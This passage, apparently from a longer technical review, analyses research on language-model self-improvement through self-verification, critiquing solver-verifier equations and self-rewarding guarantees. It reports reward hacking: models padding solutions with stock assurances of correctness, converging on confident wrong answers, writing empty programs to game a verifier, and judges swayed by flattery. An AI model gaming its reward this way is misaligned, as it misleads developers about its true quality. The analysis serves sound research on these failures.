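In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe this process with a pair of equations. They call the generator the solver and measure both roles by uncertainty, the negative log-probability that the model gives to an answer. The solver's uncertainty, Uₛ, is the average over one random answer per prompt. To measure the verifier's uncertainty, Uᵥ, they have the model write 16 answers per prompt and score them. They discard the low-scoring answers, select the remaining answer with the highest log-probability per word, and average the uncertainty of the selected answers across prompts. Training then makes the selected answers more probable.

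The gap G = Uₛ − Uᵥ shows how much more probable the selected answers are than ordinary ones. Sun and colleagues assume that this gap drives all progress. With one constant fewer than in their version, the equations are

dUₛ/dt = −αₛ(G − g)

dUᵥ/dt = −αᵥ(G − g)

Here t counts passes through the training prompts, αₛ and αᵥ are the speeds at which the two roles improve, and g is a leftover gap at which progress stops. The model assumes that αₛ is larger than αᵥ and that neither is negative. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

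dG/dt = −(αₛ − αᵥ)(G − g)

so the gap closes exponentially:

G(t) = g + (G₀ − g) × exp(−(αₛ − αᵥ)t)

Over the whole run, the gap shrinks by G₀ − g. The solver's uncertainty falls αₛ/(αₛ − αᵥ) times as fast as the gap does, so

final Uₛ = starting Uₛ − (G₀ − g) × αₛ/(αₛ − αᵥ)

Suppose that Uₛ starts at 100 and Uᵥ at 70, with αₛ = 0.4, αᵥ = 0.1 and g = 3. The equations then give:

| Passes | Uₛ | Uᵥ | Gap |
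|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| 1 | 90.7 | 67.7 | 23.0 |
| 2 | 83.8 | 65.9 | 17.8 |
| 5 | 72.0 | 63.0 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 65.8 | 61.4 | 4.3 |
| (limit) | 64 | 61 | 3 |

By the formula for the final level, if Uₛ started at 110 instead of 100 and Uᵥ still started at 70, the final Uₛ would be 60.7 instead of 64. A solver that started worse would end up better, because the larger gap also makes the verifier improve more. Sun and colleagues take this to mean that a larger gap allows more improvement, but it is hard to believe that making a generator worse would raise its final ability.

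### How well the equations fit

Sun and colleagues trained four small Phi and Llama models on their own selected answers for ten passes. Exponential curves fitted the uncertainties with an R² above 0.9. Accuracy usually rose. On the training problems, Phi-4-mini improved from 30.3% to 45.1% on MATH and from 73.4% to 88.5% on GSM8K.

The close fit is only moderate evidence for the theory. An exponential with an adjustable start, speed and limit will fit most curves that level off. A harder test would be to forecast the final level from the first few passes, which is how Sun and colleagues suggest using the equations. The fall in the uncertainties is also unsurprising, because the training loss is Uᵥ itself.

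Uncertainty is a self-reward, and it sometimes fell without any improvement in true quality. Accuracy rose as uncertainty fell in 22 of 24 combinations of model, task and scoring method, and both exceptions were Phi-3.5-mini on MATH. When the models scored their MATH answers with a plain true or false, two Phi models became less accurate after several passes while their uncertainty kept falling. Sun and colleagues suspect that the selected answers were confident but wrong. On GSM8K, the answers that Llama-3.2-3B selected were eventually less accurate than its ordinary ones. Exponential curves still fitted the uncertainties in these runs, so a good fit does not rule out exploitation.

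### Why the equations predict only a ceiling

True quality does not appear in the equations, and the solver's uncertainty can only fall toward its limit. This would be true even if the verifier got worse. With αᵥ = −0.1 in the example, Uᵥ would rise from 70 to 75.4, and Uₛ would level off at 78.4 instead of 64. The solver would stop improving sooner, but it would never get worse. To predict exploitation, the model would need an equation for true quality that lets it reverse direction during training, as it does when D changes sign.

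This assumption is doubtful. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* reports how training three Qwen2.5 models only to solve problems changed their accuracy at judging another model's solutions. Accuracy rose by 0.4 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, fell by 4.6 for the 3-billion one and rose by 4.4 for the 7-billion one. The test is indirect, because the training used true answers and the models didn't judge their own solutions, but the results give little reason to expect αᵥ to be reliably positive. With αᵥ = 0, the solver in the example could only get down to 73, just above the verifier's starting level.

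A judge can also get clearly worse. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, studied models that both generate images and judge how well an image matches a prompt. They trained the generator on scores from either a frozen judge or one that shared the generator's changing weights. To check whether the judge had changed, they regularly had each judge score the same pairs of good and bad images. The frozen judge's ranking accuracy (AUC) stayed at 0.81, while the shared judge's fell to 0.63. Training never rewarded the judge for becoming more lenient, so its decline was a side effect of updating the generator.

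Freezing the judge prevented this damage but did not stop the generator from exploiting it. Scores on GenEval, a test of whether images match their prompts, fell by 7.6 points with the frozen judge and 9.4 with the shared one. As the generator changed, the frozen judge's correlation with a panel of outside scorers dropped from 0.76 to 0.18. Chen and Pan then retrained the judge on its own labels for new images. Each retraining restored some agreement with the panel, but the peak fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds.

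Language models can improve for a long time before failing in the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) asked Qwen3-4B-Base whether each of its answers was correct and used the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. The judge always had the model's latest weights. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the reward was based on the true answers, although some of the gain may have come from learning the required answer format. When training continued much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the model filled its solutions with stock assurances that the answer was right.

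In these experiments, a frozen copy of the starting model worked about as well as the changing judge. This suggests that changes in the judge mattered less here than the weaknesses it started with. Dash and colleagues saw a larger difference. Their model collapsed with a changing verifier but not with a frozen one, although the run that collapsed was twice as long as the other.

### A guarantee for repeated self-rewarding

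*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a more optimistic theory. Its self-reward is the log-probability the current model gives to an answer, so the judge changes every round. In each round, the developer collects n prompts with two answers each and trains the model toward an exponential tilt of its current distribution.

With perfect training, each round would apply the exponent 1 + 1/β from the section on sharpening to the answer probabilities, so the total exponent after T rounds would be (1 + 1/β)^T. If the starting model remained the judge throughout, the total exponent would be only 1 + T/β. For three answers with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 and β = 1, four rounds raise the first answer's probability to 0.89 with an updated judge and 0.62 with a frozen one. Updating the judge speeds up sharpening but doesn't change which answer is most likely.

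Real training uses a limited sample, and the theorem bounds the resulting error. It counts a prompt as a failure if the final model gives its own top answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. Apart from constants and logarithms, the share of failures is at most

1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √C / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)]

C is the coverage coefficient from the section on sharpening, the average of 1 / p(top answer) for the starting model. Across all prompts and rounds, c is the lowest probability of a top answer, and γ is the smallest difference in log-probability between the top two answers.

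The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the C term, which represents the starting model's influence, shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. For n = 10,000, c = 0.04, C = 25 and γ = δ = 0.5, the bound is 0.40 after one round, 0.24 after two and 0.21 after three, and it approaches a limit of 0.20 with more rounds. Quadrupling n would halve this limit.

Fu and colleagues also show that, in the worst case, a single round must fail on a share of prompts of order √(C × log|Π| / n), where |Π| is again the number of models that training could produce. They conclude that repeated rounds can make up for a poor starting model when one round cannot.

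### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem as stated does not support that conclusion. The minimum c includes the starting model, so every starting top answer has a probability of at least c, and C cannot exceed 1/c. The fading term is therefore never larger than the permanent term, even after one round, and all further rounds together can at most halve the bound. A very unsure starting model makes c small, which raises the permanent term. Taking the minimum only over later rounds would avoid this problem but would assume that later models are confident, which is much of what the theorem is meant to prove.

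The proof also assumes that the model can represent the ideal result of each round and that the top two answers never come too close in probability.

For self-verification, the main limitation is that the definition of failure does not depend on whether answers are correct. Unlike Huang and colleagues' definition of sharpening, it also does not require the final model to prefer the same answer as the starting model. A model that answered "0" to every question would have no failures, and the collapsed model in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, which gave nearly the same answer to everything, would look like a success.

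A model that converges to consistency therefore converges to what the developer wanted only on prompts where its final top answer is good. With perfect training, those are the prompts where the starting model's most likely answer was already right, no matter how many rounds follow.

Using the model's own probabilities as the reward also prevents the judge from raising its scores for all answers at once, because probabilities sum to one. A model that writes verdicts can learn to approve almost every answer. Written verdicts are a common form of self-reward, and the guarantee does not cover them.

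### Adding a little outside information

Showing the judge a small number of true answers can largely prevent the collapse. When Rentschler and Roberts repeated their long runs with true answers for 10% of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. Averaging the verdicts of four different models, without any true answers, did not prevent the collapse.

They suggest that the known answers anchor the judge's standard of correctness. The logarithm in the reward may also help. If a stock phrase raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.99, the reward rises by only about 0.1. If the judge detects a wrong answer and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.001, the reward is −6.9. One such penalty cancels about 70 of the small gains, and because the model uses the same weights for every problem, it can make the phrase less likely on all of them.

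Sun and colleagues tested a different kind of outside information by replacing some of the selected answers with answers from a larger model, DeepSeek-V3. Compared with self-training alone, this raised accuracy on MATH by 3.4 points for Llama-3.2-3B and 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini. It did not help on GSM8K, where DeepSeek-V3 was right 91% of the time and both small models reached about 89% by themselves.

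An extended version of their equations predicts that the total amount of outside data matters but its timing does not. Timing made little difference in most cases, but for Llama on MATH, adding all the data at the start gave 53.5% and adding it near the end gave 51.3%. That 2.2-point gap is about two-thirds of the average benefit of the data.

### Learning to find flaws from reference solutions

Checking a solution against the correct final answer can show that it is wrong, but not where it went wrong. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, train a verifier to locate errors by using one model as both teacher and student. Both roles receive the problem and an attempted solution, but only the teacher also receives a correct reference solution. The student writes a verdict and feedback, and training moves its word probabilities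 at each point toward those the teacher would give. A further reward for correct verdicts improves the student's judgment. After training, the verifier works without reference solutions.

The verifier then guides revision. The generator writes a solution, the verifier accepts it or explains what is wrong, and the generator tries again, for up to 20 rounds. Wu and Raghunathan tested this with Qwen3-8B on problems that it solved less than 20% of the time ("hard") or never in 32 attempts ("hardest"). The final accuracies, in percent, were:

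| Problems | Untrained verifier | Trained verifier | Qwen3-32B without a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard maths | 20.6 | 27.4 | 17.8 |
| Hard science | 11.4 | 42.4 | 25.1 |
| Hardest science | 2.1 | 21.0 | 8.9 |

Without any verifier, Qwen3-8B scored 11.5% on the hard science problems and 1.5% on the hardest, so its untrained self-verification was almost useless there. The gain in maths was smaller, with accuracy on the hard problems in the table rising by about a third. Wu and Raghunathan describe the method as roughly doubling accuracy on hard maths, but that is the best case.

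The untrained verifier gave higher and higher scores over successive rounds while accuracy stayed flat. At the same acceptance rate, solutions accepted by the trained verifier were correct three to five times as often. Its feedback was also better. When Wu and Raghunathan supplied perfect verdicts, adding the untrained verifier's feedback raised accuracy on hard maths problems by 5.2 points, and using the trained verifier's feedback instead added another 3.2. Training only on whether verdicts were correct helped much less than the full method.

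Next, they froze the trained verifier and used its feedback while training a generator that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. The reward depended on whether the final revised answer was correct. First-attempt accuracy on hard maths problems rose from 36.7% to 47.7% with no verifier at test time. The same amount of extra ordinary training brought no gain.

Most of this improvement came from practice at revising, with true answers as the reward, rather than from the trained verifier. Over both groups of maths problems, first-attempt accuracy was 23.7% before this stage. It rose to 29.8% when the model trained with its own untrained feedback, and to 31.2% when it trained with the trained verifier's feedback. The trained verifier made a larger difference after 20 rounds of revision, when accuracy was 43.3% with its feedback and 39.4% with the untrained feedback. The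 experiment covers only one cycle, so it does not show whether generator and verifier would keep improving each other.

### Training both roles with correctness labels

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* describes a loop in which a model keeps changing as both generator and verifier. The model trains for a while on solving maths problems, then on judging the solutions it has just written, and repeats. An answer key provides the reward in both phases.

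Half of the solutions in each judging batch are right and half are wrong. On such a batch, the share of correct verdicts is

(TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2 = (1 + D) / 2

so the reward directly favours higher discrimination.

Here are the average accuracies on six maths benchmarks after 1,000 training steps:

| Model | Solving only | Both in every step | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2% | 21.1% | 22.7% |
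| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5% | 28.5% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9% | 37.2% | 40.3% |

Alternating improved the average for every model, though by only 0.9 to 2.5 points, and some individual benchmarks got worse. Combining both goals in every step was less reliable.

Some shortcuts remain even when the labels are correct. *$V_1$* (2026) trains one model to write programs and to score them in pairs, and describes two ways this can go wrong. The verifier may give every program a safe middle score. The generator may also start writing empty programs, because they are easy to recognise as wrong, which earns the verifier a high reward. The second problem arises when both programs in a pair are wrong, so the choice of training pairs matters.

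### Judgments of value

Many tasks that developers care about have no answer key. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model compares two answers and picks the one that better follows a written principle, such as avoiding harm. Developers then train a preference model on these choices and use its score as the reward. To find out how often such a judge is wrong, they have to compare its judgments with those of humans, which may also be wrong.

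If the judge's errors are unrelated to the raters' errors, the comparison makes the judge look worse than it is but does not change the sign of D. Shared errors can make a worthless judge look useful. Suppose that a model writes equal numbers of four kinds of answers:

| Answer | Raters approve | Verifier accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Good and flattering | 95% | 90% |
| Good and plain | 65% | 30% |
| Bad and flattering | 55% | 90% |
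| Bad and plain | 25% | 30% |

The verifier reacts only to flattery. It accepts 60% of good answers and 60% of bad ones, so its true D is zero. But it accepts 68% of the answers that raters approve and 49% of those they reject, so its D appears to be 0.19. A verifier that ignored flattery and had a true D of 0.45 would also appear to have a D of 0.19, so the developer cannot tell from the ratings alone which of the two it has.

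People can also disagree without anyone being mistaken, because they want different things. The covariance condition from the section on filtering still applies, because it works for any numerical measure of quality, including one group's approval. Suppose two groups each approve half of the answers, and the verifier accepts half. If D is 0.4 by the first group's standards and −0.3 by the second's, filtering raises the first group's approval by 20 points and lowers the second's by 15. The theory predicts both changes, but whether the result is an improvement depends on how much weight the developer gives each group.

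The conditions on coverage also carry over, because they concern the probabilities of answers that someone has already judged good. Consistency becomes a more doubtful goal, because sharpening could remove random mistakes in arithmetic but may only remove a reasonable minority view on a disputed question. For example, if a model takes one side of a moral question 60% of the time and the other 40%, sharpening with an exponent of 4 changes the split to 84% and 16%.

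Methods that need a single right answer do not transfer easily to requests for advice. Two good replies can differ completely, so a mismatch with a reference or with the judge's own reply is not evidence of an error. Checklists are more promising, but their usefulness depends on who writes them. With the same outside verifier, the model that Dash and colleagues trained scored 75.1% on IFEval using checklists written by the starting model, 82.4% using DeepSeek-R1's and 85.9% using the actual requirements. A principle such as "be respectful" has no agreed list of requirements to compare a checklist with.

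A developer can still measure D separately for each group, using several answers to the same request, and repeat the measurement as the model changes. If ratings of new answers rise along with the score, the answers may be better, or the model may have learned to exploit the raters as well as the judge. To tell which, the developer needs more careful judgments than the original ratings, for example from people who check what happened when someone followed the advice.
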